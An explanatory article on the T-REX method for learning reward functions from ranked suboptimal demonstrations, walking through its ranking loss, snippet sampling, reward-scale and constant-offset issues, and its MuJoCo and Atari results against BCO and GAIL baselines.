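# Trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX) and its Atari and MuJoCo results

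## What problem was T-REX built to solve?

Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation (T-REX) is a machine-learning method for teaching an agent a task from examples of the task done badly. Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced it in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) because agents that learned from demonstrations with earlier methods usually ended up no better than the demonstrator. T-REX takes a set of demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best, uses the ranking to learn a function that scores situations, and then trains an agent to maximize its total score. The paper's main claim is that the agent often does better than the best demonstration in the set.

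### States, rewards and policies

T-REX is used in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent takes an action in its current state and moves to a new one. For a simulated robot learning to walk down a corridor, the state might be the position and speed of its body and joints, and the action might be a set of forces at the joints. A reward function assigns a number to each state, which in this case could be the robot's forward speed. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which gives the probability of each action in every state.

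One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states that the agent passed through, and adding up the reward along a trajectory gives its return. Later rewards usually count for a little less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy π with the highest expected return,

J(π) = E[r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …],

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the successive states and E is the average over the runs that π might produce.

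The only reinforcement learning algorithm that matters for T-REX is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO runs the current policy to collect data, makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and repeats. A clipping rule removes the gain from moving an action's probability far from its old value in one update, because unrestricted updates often ruin the policy.

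All of this assumes that somebody can write down the reward function, which is easy for a video game with a score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where it is hard. They warn that a simple substitute reward function often produces behaviour that earns the reward without doing what people wanted.

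Imitation learning replaces the reward with demonstrations. The 2019 survey *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* divides the field into behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning. Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrator's action in each state as correct and trains a policy to reproduce it by supervised learning. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour, then runs reinforcement learning on that reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", which is an assumption that fails when the demonstrator performs suboptimally.

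### Why imitation tends to stop at the demonstrator's level

A cloned policy copies the demonstrator's mistakes along with the skill. If the person steering the corridor robot makes it stumble every few steps, cloning trains the policy to stumble too. The usual IRL methods are also limited by the demonstrator. A reward function could in principle favour better behaviour than the demonstrations it was learned from, but these methods search for one under which the demonstrations are optimal, or nearly so. If the demonstrator gets the robot five metres down the corridor before time runs out, a reward that peaks at the five-metre mark makes this behaviour look ideal, and a policy trained on that reward will go to the mark and stay there.

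Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, made the connection exact for one widely used form of IRL. They described a policy by its occupancy measure, which is how often (with discounting) it visits each state-action pair. They proved that if IRL may pick any reward function, with no penalty for complexity, then reinforcement learning on the result reproduces the demonstrator's occupancy measure. A policy's return is the sum of frequency times reward over all state-action pairs, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward function, including the true, unspecified one. Practical methods work from a finite number of demonstrations and match the frequencies only roughly, so their policies may earn somewhat more or less than the demonstrator, but nothing in their objective favors earning more.

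This limit has exceptions. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict moves in human chess games, using only players rated 1000 or lower, and it played at a rating of about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about the same level. This worked only when the model almost always played its single most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players and cancels out the blunders they do not share. Choosing moves in the proportions found in the data instead gives an average of the players, which under the paper's assumptions cannot beat the best of them. When the cap was 1500, the model did not surpass its players, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less diverse data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of denoising as one of three ways a model can surpass its sources, alongside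 skill selection and skill generalization. However, voting cannot correct a weakness that all the demonstrators share, and T-REX is meant for that harder case, where there are only a handful of demonstrations and all of them may be poor.

### What a ranking rules out

Another weakness of IRL is that demonstrations alone do very little to narrow down the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. Suppose three runs of the corridor robot, each 100 steps long, end 2, 5 and 9 metres from the start. Under the all-zero reward, every possible run has a return of 0, so all three count as optimal, even the 2-metre run. The same argument applies to any set of demonstrations.

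Ng and Russell knew about this and added rules for choosing among the rewards that fit. One of them, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favours rewards that give a wide margin between the best action and the next best. Such rules can rule out the zero reward, but they keep the assumption that the demonstrator acted optimally.

A ranking gets rid of it differently. Suppose the learner also knows that the 5-metre run was better than the 2-metre run. A reward function that respects this must give the 5-metre run a strictly higher return, and 0 is not greater than 0. One strict comparison is enough. It also excludes every constant reward when the two runs are equally long, because at +1 per step both of them collect 100. (If the better runs also last longer, a constant reward can put whole runs in the right order.)

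A ranking does not identify the true reward. A reward for every metre travelled correctly ranks demonstrations that cover 2, 5 and 9 metres, but so does a reward that stops increasing after the ninth metre. A policy trained on the second reward would gain nothing from a tenth metre. Beating the best demonstration therefore depends on extrapolation, meaning that the learned reward must also correctly rank trajectories that are better than any demonstration. Brown and colleagues expect that fitting many comparisons at once will lead the reward to rely on features that increase with rank, and that these features will still indicate better performance beyond the demonstrations. They acknowledge that the reward could overfit the ranking instead, and they rely on experiments to support their expectation.

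### The task, and two meanings of success

The learner receives m trajectories τ₁, …, τₘ, ranked from worst to best, so that τⱼ is better than τᵢ whenever i < j. Each trajectory contains only observations, such as screen images or robot states. The learner is not given the demonstrator's actions or any trajectory's true return, which is the total reward the trajectory earns under the task's real reward function. In the corridor example, the ranking would show that the 9-metre run beat the 5-metre run, but not by how much. From these ranked trajectories, the learner must find a reward function such that a policy trained to maximise it outperforms the demonstrations under the real reward. T-REX does this by fitting a neural network whose predicted return, the sum of the learned reward over a trajectory, is higher for higher-ranked trajectories.

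Learning without recorded actions makes more demonstrations usable. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, mention the many tutorial videos on YouTube, which show what happens but not the control signals behind it. Niekum, one of T-REX's inventors, suggests in the lecture slides *Imitation Learning* that the ranking can come from asking people, or from watching a learner slowly improve and assuming that later attempts are better. The demonstrations do need to differ in quality. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point out that ranking methods do not apply when several demonstrators are equally good but specialise in different tasks.

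*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), which introduced a successor called D-REX, defines two senses in which a policy can outperform its demonstrations. In the weaker sense, the policy's expected true return exceeds the average true return of the demonstrations. In the stronger sense, it exceeds the true return of the best demonstration. The corridor runs average about 5.3 metres and the best is 9, so a policy that averages 7 metres outperforms them only in the weaker sense. The stronger standard is severe in one respect, because it compares a policy's average with a single run that may have been lucky.

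T-REX's main claim is that it can outperform the best demonstration, but the later theory concerns the average one. Brown, Goo and Niekum prove that a policy will beat the average demonstration if the demonstrations fall short of the best possible policy by more than a bound on the return lost to errors in the learned reward and in policy training. That bound grows quickly with the time horizon. At γ = 0.99, a worst-case error of 0.01 in the learned reward requires a shortfall of 2 in return, before counting any failure of the policy training. Poor demonstrations make the condition easier to meet because they leave more room for improvement. But the size of the reward error is unknown in practice, so the theorem can't be used to predict whether T-REX will work on a given game.

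### From comparisons during training to a ranking given in advance

Methods for learning a reward from comparisons existed before 2019. Christiano and colleagues had people watch pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and pick the better one. A neural network learned a reward from the answers while a policy trained on that reward and supplied new clips to compare. People spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each task, judging several hundred to several thousand pairs.

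Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added demonstrations. They trained a policy to imitate an expert, then improved it using a reward learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. In most experiments, a program with access to the game score made these comparisons instead of a person. They report surpassing the demonstrator in 2 of 9 games, while Brown and colleagues count 3 from the same results. The demonstrator was hard to surpass, since the demonstrations were, according to Brown and colleagues, 38 times better on average than the ones they gave T-REX.

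In T-REX, someone ranks the demonstrations once, a network learns a reward function from that ranking, and the policy then trains on that reward without further feedback. Ranking the 12 demonstrations used for each Atari game takes at most 66 pairwise comparisons. T-REX also does not need the demonstrator's actions, which the method of Ibarz and colleagues relied on.

Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons during training stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. T-REX loses this safeguard because nobody corrects the reward once policy training begins. If the policy reaches situations where the reward is wrong, the error will persist.

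### Test beds and baselines

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on tasks with a known reward. They hid the reward from the learner and used it afterwards to evaluate the policy, though in most experiments they also used it to rank the demonstrations. Three of the tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where robots called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant have to move forward as fast as they can without falling. The main Atari test uses eight games for the Atari 2600 console. Researchers usually run these games on the software platform introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) says the games are popular partly because they are varied and because outsiders designed them, so experimenters could not make them favour a particular method.

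The paper compares T-REX with two imitation methods. In Behavioral Cloning from Observation (BCO; Torabi et al.), the agent first acts at random to learn which action leads from one state to the next. It then infers the actions missing from a demonstration and learns to copy them. Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL; Ho and Ermon) trains a policy against a classifier until the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. Unlike BCO and T-REX, GAIL is given the demonstrator's actions. Both baselines try to imitate the demonstrations, so they would probably do poorly when the demonstrations are poor. Outscoring them is therefore weaker evidence for T-REX than outscoring the best demonstration.

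## How does a ranking become a reward function?

T-REX treats the ranking as a classification problem. Training adjusts the reward network so that, of two pieces of demonstration, the one from the better run gets the higher total reward. This stage takes little compute because no policy has to run. Conventional IRL often has to train a policy for every reward function it considers. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, estimate that one such candidate takes more than ten hours on Atari. Their own method, Bayesian REX, scores candidates with a ranking loss like T-REX's. After learning a set of features from the demonstrations, it draws 100,000 candidates in about five minutes on a laptop.

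### One training step

Write r(s) for the reward that the network gives to state s. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Choose two demonstrations at random, one ranked above the other.
2. Cut a snippet, a short stretch of consecutive observations, from each. Both snippets have the same length.
3. Run every observation through the network and add up the rewards in each snippet. Call the two sums R_worse and R_better, after the rank of the demonstration each snippet came from.
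4. Turn the two sums into a probability that the second snippet is the better one.
5. Compute the loss, which is large when that probability is low.
6. Change the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Step 4 uses the Bradley–Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that an item wins a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. T-REX takes the exponential of a snippet's summed reward as its strength, so

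P = exp(R_better) / (exp(R_worse) + exp(R_better)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_better − R_worse))).

The second form shows that only the difference between the sums matters. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that summed reward is a poor model of how people judge clips. In most of the T-REX experiments, however, the labels came from game scores or simulator rewards, and the formula is mainly a smooth substitute for the strict requirement that R_better exceed R_worse.

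The loss is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty in classification. Over all training pairs it is

L(θ) = −Σ log P,

where θ stands for the network's weights. For a single pair, the gradient is

∇L = −(1 − P) × (Σ ∇r(s) over the better snippet − Σ ∇r(s) over the worse snippet).

A step against this gradient raises the rewards of states in the better snippet and lowers those of states in the worse one. The factor 1 − P scales these changes, so pairs that the network already orders correctly with high confidence have almost no effect.

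Suppose the network's rewards sum to 0.7 over the worse snippet and 1.2 over the better one. The difference of 0.5 gives P = 0.62 and a loss of 0.47. The factor 1 − P, which scales the update, is 0.38. If the update moves the sums to 0.6 and 1.3, P rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.40. If the original sums were reversed, with 1.2 for the worse snippet, P would be 0.38 and the loss 0.97. The scaling factor would then be 0.62, about 1.6 times as large.

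Each label applies to a whole snippet and doesn't show which states made it better, so the network has to learn that from many pairs. If a kind of state appears equally often in snippets from better and worse runs, the updates that raise and lower its reward cancel out. A kind that appears more often in better runs gains reward, whether or not it made those runs better.

### Where extrapolation comes from

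The simplest reward has one feature and one weight, such as r = w × speed for the corridor robot. Its three 100-step runs covered 2, 5 and 9 metres, so at a steady pace it moved 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09 metres per step. Over a 50-step snippet, the summed rewards are w, 2.5w and 4.5w.

At w = 0, every comparison has P = 0.5. The difference for the 2-metre and 5-metre runs is 1.5w, so the loss initially falls at a rate of 0.75 as w increases. The other two pairs also push w upwards because the better run is faster in each. When w reaches 1, the network gives the three correct orderings probabilities of 0.82, 0.88 and 0.97.

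A run at 0.15 metres per step, faster than any demonstration, has a 50-step sum of 7.5, against 4.5 for the best demonstration. A policy trained on this reward will therefore run as fast as it can, although the demonstrations were all slow and nothing specified speed as the goal. T-REX relies on this effect, so the demonstrations only have to show the direction of improvement.

Extrapolation works here because a reward with one weight has to continue in a straight line. A large network's reward can bend. The networks T-REX used for MuJoCo consist of units that output either zero or a linear function of their inputs, so far enough from the data, the reward also becomes a straight line in any given direction. But the demonstrations constrain the slope there only indirectly, and it could have the wrong sign.

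A more basic failure occurs when a feature tracks rank only within the demonstrations. Suppose the robot leans forward by 4, 10 and 18 degrees in the three runs, in exact proportion to its speed. With suitable weights, a reward for leaning then gives every demonstration the same predicted return as a reward for speed, so the two have the same loss. A policy trained on the leaning reward may learn to lean until it topples over. If the network sees both features, how it divides weight between them depends on incidental details such as whether the lean is in degrees or radians.

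More comparisons among the same three runs would not help, because when speed and lean always rise together, every comparison fits both rewards. A fourth run in which the robot leaned a long way but hardly moved would distinguish them, provided it was correctly ranked low. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues consider rewards that are weighted sums of features, where each comparison rules out all the weightings on one side of a plane. If the planes fall at random, each comparison removes about half of the remaining wrong weightings, and seven comparisons remove 99% of them. Real demonstrations don't provide random planes, so comparisons between them can rule out fewer weightings.

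Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a related limit. Even unlimited feedback in one environment can be consistent with several rewards if runs in a second environment can differ in ways that runs in the first cannot. T-REX trains and tests its policies in the same environment, so this limit matters less to its results than the narrow range of behaviour in its demonstrations.

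In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced this failure with the same kind of loss. They trained rewards for three simulated robot-arm tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, far more than T-REX used. In one task, the robot brings a spoon to a patient's mouth. The spoon approached from the front in nearly all the training runs, and the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The resulting policy tended to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In another task, where the arm has to touch a target, the policy folded the arm and spun it.

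| Task | Held-out comparisons ordered correctly | Success of policy trained on the learned reward | Success of policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor policy training does not explain the gap, because in all three tasks the failed policy scored higher on the learned reward than the successful one. For T-REX, a low loss, even on held-out comparisons, is therefore weak evidence that the reward will stay reliable once a policy starts to maximise it. A more useful test is to check the reward on trajectories better than any demonstration. Brown and colleagues did this, but it requires the true return.

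### Why T-REX trains on snippets

Twelve ranked demonstrations make 66 pairs, but the 11 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply the other 55. If the second run must score above the first and the third above the second, then the third must also score above the first. A network with thousands of weights could satisfy 11 inequalities in many ways, for example by recognising one odd moment in each run.

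Cutting demonstrations into snippets gives the network many more comparisons to train on. A 1,000-step demonstration contains 951 snippets of length 50, so one pair of demonstrations yields about 900,000 snippet pairs, and 66 pairs yield about 60 million. Most of these overlap heavily, and they add no new behaviour. But a reward that orders thousands of them correctly can't depend on one odd moment, since most snippets won't include it. Each label also compares sums over 50 states instead of 1,000, so fewer states could explain it.

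Some labels are wrong because a snippet inherits the rank of its demonstration even when it is worse than the snippet it is compared with. For example, a stumble from the 9-metre run may be ranked above a few good strides from the 2-metre run. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the labels noisy, but they do not estimate how often the labels are wrong.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how often the labels are wrong. Suppose the true returns of snippets from each demonstration follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ, and the means of two demonstrations differ by d. If we draw one snippet at random from each, the difference in their returns has mean d and standard deviation σ√2, so the label is wrong with probability Φ(−d / (σ√2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

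| Gap between the demonstrations' means | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 36% |
| 1σ | 24% |
| 2σ | 8% |

For 12 demonstrations spaced evenly at 0.5σ, the average error rate over all 66 pairs is about 13%. The 11 pairs of neighbours in the ranking account for nearly half of the errors, and leaving them out would reduce the rate to about 9%. Brown and colleagues similarly discarded close pairs in the MuJoCo experiments for D-REX, where the ranking came from the amount of random noise in a policy's actions. They report that leaving out pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3 made training more stable.

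Longer snippets also have fewer wrong labels. If the steps vary independently, doubling the length doubles the average gap in return between two snippets but multiplies its spread by only √2. A pair with 24% wrong labels at length 50 would have 16% at length 100 and 31% at length 25. Real steps are not independent, because a stumble lasts for several of them, so the gain from extra length is probably smaller.

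Random errors of this kind do less damage than the percentages suggest. If 24% of the labels for some type of comparison are wrong, the loss is lowest when the network gives the better side a probability of 0.76, which corresponds to a difference of 1.15 between the sums. The errors shrink this difference but reverse it only if they exceed 50%. Systematic errors are more harmful because the network would fit them as readily as any other pattern. For example, in many games the opening looks much the same however well the player does, and a late stretch of a poor run may show more progress than an early stretch of a good one. Ranking whole demonstrations in the wrong order is also a systematic error, because it affects every comparison between their snippets.

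### What the loss leaves undetermined

Add a constant c to the reward of every state. Both snippets have the same length L, so both sums rise by Lc, and the difference is unchanged:

(R_better + Lc) − (R_worse + Lc) = R_better − R_worse.

The probability, the loss and the gradient are therefore the same for every value of c. The data cannot determine c, so the network's constant depends on its random starting weights and its training.

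This would be harmless if every episode had the same length, since each policy's return would shift by the same amount. It matters when the agent's behaviour affects when the episode ends. Suppose that a robot can run well but falls after 100 steps, which ends the episode, or stand still for 1,000 steps. It could also fall over on its first step. Ignoring discounting, three rewards with exactly the same loss recommend three different policies:

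| Constant added | Run, then fall after 100 steps | Stand still for 1,000 steps | Fall on the first step | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | Run |
| +0.05 | 25 | 50 | 0.05 | Stand still |
| −0.5 | −30 | −500 | −0.5 | Fall at once |

In the example, running earns a reward of 0.2 per step, and standing or falling earns 0. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons based on summed reward may fail to identify a suitable reward function when runs from the same state can have different lengths.

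*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes two remedies. One is to make every episode the same length. The other is to treat a finished episode as continuing forever in a final state with zero reward, which gives the other rewards a fixed point of comparison. T-REX uses neither on Atari, where the length of a game depends on how long the player survives. In MuJoCo, the problem applies to Hopper and Ant, whose episodes end when the robot falls, but not to HalfCheetah, whose episodes always run to the time limit.

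Two later papers show how a learned reward can favor an agent that does nothing. For Bayesian REX, Brown and colleagues tested a policy in the shooting game Beam Rider that never took an action. It scored nothing and survived for 99,994 steps, until the emulator timed out. Its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 over about 2,965 steps for the best of four policies that played the game. The idle policy earned about a nineteenth as much predicted reward per step, but it lasted 34 times as long. With D-REX, Brown and colleagues found that an agent would sometimes stay on a game's start screen and collect small rewards indefinitely. They added four demonstrations of doing nothing and ranked them last. This ranking lowers the reward of idle screens relative to active play, but the loss still does not determine how far either reward is from zero.

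Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the order of any two trajectories unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves this in a more general form. A ranking alone therefore cannot determine the scale of the reward, but the scale does affect the loss. In the worked pair, multiplying by 10 turns the difference of 0.5 into 5, raises P from 0.62 to 0.993 and cuts the loss from 0.47 to 0.007. If the network orders every training pair correctly, larger rewards always give a lower loss, so the rewards keep growing for as long as training continues. Wrong labels stop this growth, because a confident mistake adds a large loss. The resulting scale reflects how predictable the labels were and how long training ran, and has no fixed relation to points or metres.

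In theory, the scale of the learned reward doesn't affect which policy is best, but in practice PPO can behave differently when rewards are very large or very small. Scale also matters whenever the learned reward is combined with something else. T-REX had to handle reward scale in both Atari and MuJoCo.

### The MuJoCo and Atari recipes

Brown and colleagues used the same loss for robots and for games, but most of the other settings differ.

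| Setting | MuJoCo | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The robot's state | A stack of four screen images, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and the score and lives masked |
| Reward network | Five networks, each with three fully connected layers of 256 units | One network with four convolutional layers, then a layer of 64 units |
| Convolutional filters | None | 16 per layer; sizes 7×7, 5×5, 3×3 and 3×3; strides 3, 2, 1 and 1 |
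| Training pairs | 5,000, drawn separately for each network | 6,000 |
| Snippet length | 50 | 50 to 100 observations |
| Choice of snippets | Random | The better snippet starts no earlier than the worse one |
| Training | 10,000 steps of 64 pairs, learning rate 0.0001 | 30,000 steps, learning rate 0.00005 |
| Reward given to PPO | Average of the five outputs, each divided by its standard deviation, plus a control penalty | The output after a sigmoid function |

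In both cases the optimiser is Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. On Atari, PPO then trains a policy on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

The five MuJoCo networks are a precaution against overfitting. Training runs for 10,000 steps of 64 pairs, so each network goes through its 5,000 pairs about 128 times, which is enough to memorise many of their peculiarities. Networks trained on different pairs should memorise different peculiarities, and averaging the networks' rewards dilutes them. Each network has its own arbitrary scale, so dividing its rewards by their standard deviation keeps the network with the largest rewards from dominating the average. The division does not remove the arbitrary constant in each network's rewards, which carries into the average. D-REX's MuJoCo recipe also subtracts a running mean, so that an average step earns about zero, and cuts training to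 1,000 steps, or about 13 passes through the data.

The control penalty lowers the reward when the robot uses large forces. It comes from the simulator's reward function, so the MuJoCo policies did not train on the learned reward alone. A reward that depends only on states cannot penalize actions directly, and Brown and colleagues defend the penalty as a standard safety assumption in robotics. They also report that a policy trained on the penalty alone does not move forward, so the incentive to walk must come from the learned reward. The penalty may still contribute to a good gait, however, and its weight relative to the learned reward depends on a scale that the ranking did not determine.

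On Atari, the network sees four images at once because a single image shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The masks remove a shortcut. If the score were visible, the network could order snippets by counting its digits and learn nothing about play. Brown and colleagues also covered game-specific displays:

- **Beam Rider:** the sector number and the number of enemy ships left
- **Enduro:** the bottom half of the dashboard, which shows the car's position in the race
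- **Seaquest:** the number of divers found and the oxygen meter
- **Hero:** the power level and the inventory

The masks make the test fairer, but choosing them requires knowing each game well. Tien and colleagues found a similar benefit in their reaching task, where removing irrelevant features such as joint angles from the input greatly improved the policy.

The most important Atari setting is the rule for when snippets start. T-REX first picks a snippet from the worse demonstration, then one from the better demonstration that starts at the same time step or later. Brown and colleagues say this worked better than random choice. They suggest that it avoids comparing a late part of a poor game with an early part of a good one, and favours rewards that increase as the game progresses.

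Because of this rule, the snippet with the better label in every training pair is also the later one, apart from ties. A reward that simply increased with elapsed time would therefore order all of those pairs correctly without using the ranking, a side effect the paper does not discuss. The masked screen shows no explicit clock in most games, but the network could use visible signs of progress, such as missing bricks in Breakout or missing aliens in Space Invaders. Such signs are also a fair measure of good play in those two games, but they may not be in others. Low training loss on Atari is therefore even weaker evidence than usual that the network has learned what separates good demonstrations from bad ones. The MuJoCo recipe avoids this problem by choosing snippets at random.

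The sigmoid handles scale by mapping every output to between 0 and 1. This also makes every reward positive, which rewards the agent for surviving. The sigmoid preserves the order of single states but not always the order of trajectories. Suppose one trajectory has two states with outputs of 0 and 6, and another has two states with outputs of 2.5 each. The first has the higher sum before the sigmoid, 6 to 5, but the lower sum after it, 1.50 to 1.85. PPO therefore maximises a slightly different reward from the one fitted with the ranking loss, and it gains little from reaching states whose outputs are far above those in the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues later dropped the sigmoid in Bayesian REX because the policies did better without it.

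### The Enduro exception

In Enduro, a racing game, a policy trained with the standard recipe, on a reward learned from short snippets, scored no points. The T-REX paper doesn't explain this result, but the snippets may have been too short to rank reliably. The player gains a point for each car passed and loses one when a car passes the player. The best demonstration scored 84 and the average one about 40. Policies of roughly this standard in the Bayesian REX experiments played for around 3,300 steps per game. At that rate, a snippet of 100 observations contains about 2.5 points of progress in the best demonstration and 1.2 in an average one. Variation from one stretch of road to the next can easily exceed this difference of little more than one car, so many of the labels were probably wrong or meaningless.

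Brown and colleagues therefore compared whole games. For each pair, they picked two full demonstrations at random, cut between 0 and 5 frames from the start of each, and kept every xth frame, with x chosen at random between 3 and 6. This reduces a game of 3,300 steps to between about 550 and 1,100 observations. They made 2,000 such pairs and trained the network for 10,000 steps.

Comparing whole games removes the label noise that snippets introduce, because each label applies to the same run that was ranked. However, the 2,000 pairs are only variations on the original 66, about 30 versions of each. The long sums also weaken the training signal. In the worked pair, a difference of 0.5 over a 50-state snippet is 0.01 per state. Over 800 states, the same 0.01 adds up to 8, which gives P = 0.9997 and a gradient close to zero. The network can therefore order every pair correctly while giving good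 and bad driving nearly the same reward per state.

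## How far did the simulated robots get beyond their best demonstration?

Brown and colleagues ran eight tests with the three MuJoCo robots. In seven of them, the policy T-REX learned travelled between 1.4 and 4.1 times as far as the best demonstration. In the eighth, with the four-legged robot Ant, it travelled less than a seventh as far.

### One learner's early attempts

To produce the demonstrations, Brown and colleagues trained a PPO agent on each robot's true reward for 500 training steps, or 64,000 simulation steps. They saved a copy of the policy every 5 training steps and recorded a run of 1,000 simulation steps from each copy. This gave them about 100 runs per robot, which they ranked by true return.

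T-REX received only runs from the bottom of that ranking, in sets that the paper calls stages. The stages were the worst 9, 12 and 24 runs for HalfCheetah, the worst 9, 12 and 18 for Hopper, and the worst 12 and 40 for Ant. Each later stage contains all the runs from the stage before it, plus some better ones. The number of ranked pairs grows faster than the number of runs, from 36 pairs for 9 runs to 780 for 40.

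This design probably suits T-REX. All the demonstrations for a robot came from one agent as it learned, so many of the differences between good and bad runs may reflect how well the agent had developed a single way of moving. There was also a lot of room for improvement, because the demonstrations were the agent's worst attempts, made before it had finished learning.

### Distances

Brown and colleagues measured performance by the robot's final position along the track. For each stage, they trained five policies with PPO on the learned reward and ran each policy five times, for 25 trials. The table gives mean distances, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column shows results for a PPO agent trained on the real reward, as a practical ceiling.

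| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | PPO on the real reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 (1.04) | 46.90 (1.89) | 7.71 (8.35) | 7.39 (4.12) | 199.11 (9.08) |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 (0.60) | 61.56 (10.96) | 23.59 (8.33) | 8.42 (3.43) | 199.11 (9.08) |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 (8.15) | 143.40 (3.84) | 57.13 (19.14) | 26.28 (12.73) | 199.11 (9.08) |
| Hopper 1 | 3.70 (0.01) | 15.13 (3.21) | 3.52 (0.14) | 8.09 (3.25) | 15.94 (1.47) |
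| Hopper 2 | 5.40 (0.12) | 10.10 (1.68) | 4.41 (1.45) | 10.99 (2.35) | 15.94 (1.47) |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 (1.64) | 15.80 (0.37) | 4.58 (1.07) | 12.63 (3.66) | 15.94 (1.47) |
| Ant 1 | 1.56 (1.28) | 4.93 (2.86) | 1.06 (1.79) | 0.95 (2.06) | 182.23 (8.98) |
| Ant 2 | 54.64 (22.09) | 7.34 (2.50) | 26.56 (12.96) | 5.84 (4.08) | 182.23 (8.98) |

The figures for the best demonstrations also have standard deviations. A single run can't have one, so these figures are probably averages over several runs of the policy that produced the best demonstration. If so, the comparison is fairer than one against a single lucky run.

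Hopper's distances are small partly because its runs are short. A Hopper step lasts 0.008 seconds in Gymnasium, the successor to the OpenAI Gym software that Brown and colleagues used, so 1,000 steps take 8 seconds. Gymnasium's documentation lists an Ant step as 0.05 seconds, so 1,000 steps take 50 seconds.

Dividing the distances gives a better idea of how much T-REX achieved:

| Robot and stage | T-REX relative to best demonstration | Best demonstration as a share of the PPO ceiling | T-REX as a share of the PPO ceiling |
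|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 3.7 times | 6% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 1.4 times | 23% | 31% |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 1.6 times | 45% | 72% |
| Hopper 1 | 4.1 times | 23% | 95% |
| Hopper 2 | 1.9 times | 34% | 63% |
| Hopper 3 | 2.0 times | 50% | 99% |
| Ant 1 | 3.2 times | 1% | 3% |
| Ant 2 | 0.13 times | 30% | 4% |

According to the paper's abstract, T-REX often achieves more than twice the performance of the best demonstration. On the simulated robots, it did so in three of eight tests, all in stage 1, where the demonstrations were worst. Hopper came close in stage 3, with a ratio of 1.99. A high ratio can come from a very low starting point. Ant's stage 1 policy more than tripled the best demonstration's distance by moving about 3.4 metres further, in a task where PPO covers 182 metres.

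The gains for HalfCheetah and Hopper are too large to put down to chance differences between PPO runs. Trials of the same policy tend to give similar results, so it is safer to treat the 25 trials as five independent results. Even then, the least certain of the six gains, HalfCheetah's in stage 2, is more than three standard errors. However, Brown and colleagues describe repeating the policy training but not the reward training, so each row may depend on a single learned reward, and the spread probably leaves out variation between learned rewards.

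### Hopper's gains and the GAIL baseline

Robots trained with T-REX travelled further than those trained with either baseline, BCO or GAIL, in six of the eight tests. The comparison with GAIL somewhat favours T-REX. Brown and colleagues trained BCO on the best demonstration alone, but they trained GAIL on all the demonstrations in a stage. GAIL cannot use a ranking, so it imitated bad runs as well as slightly better ones. It might have done better with only the best run, although it would then have had less data.

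GAIL beat the best Hopper demonstration in all three stages, with 8.1 metres against 3.7, 11.0 against 5.4 and 12.6 against 8.0. The paper's discussion does not mention this. It says that BCO and GAIL usually fail to beat even the average demonstration because they try to imitate the demonstrator. That fits the HalfCheetah results but not GAIL's results on Hopper.

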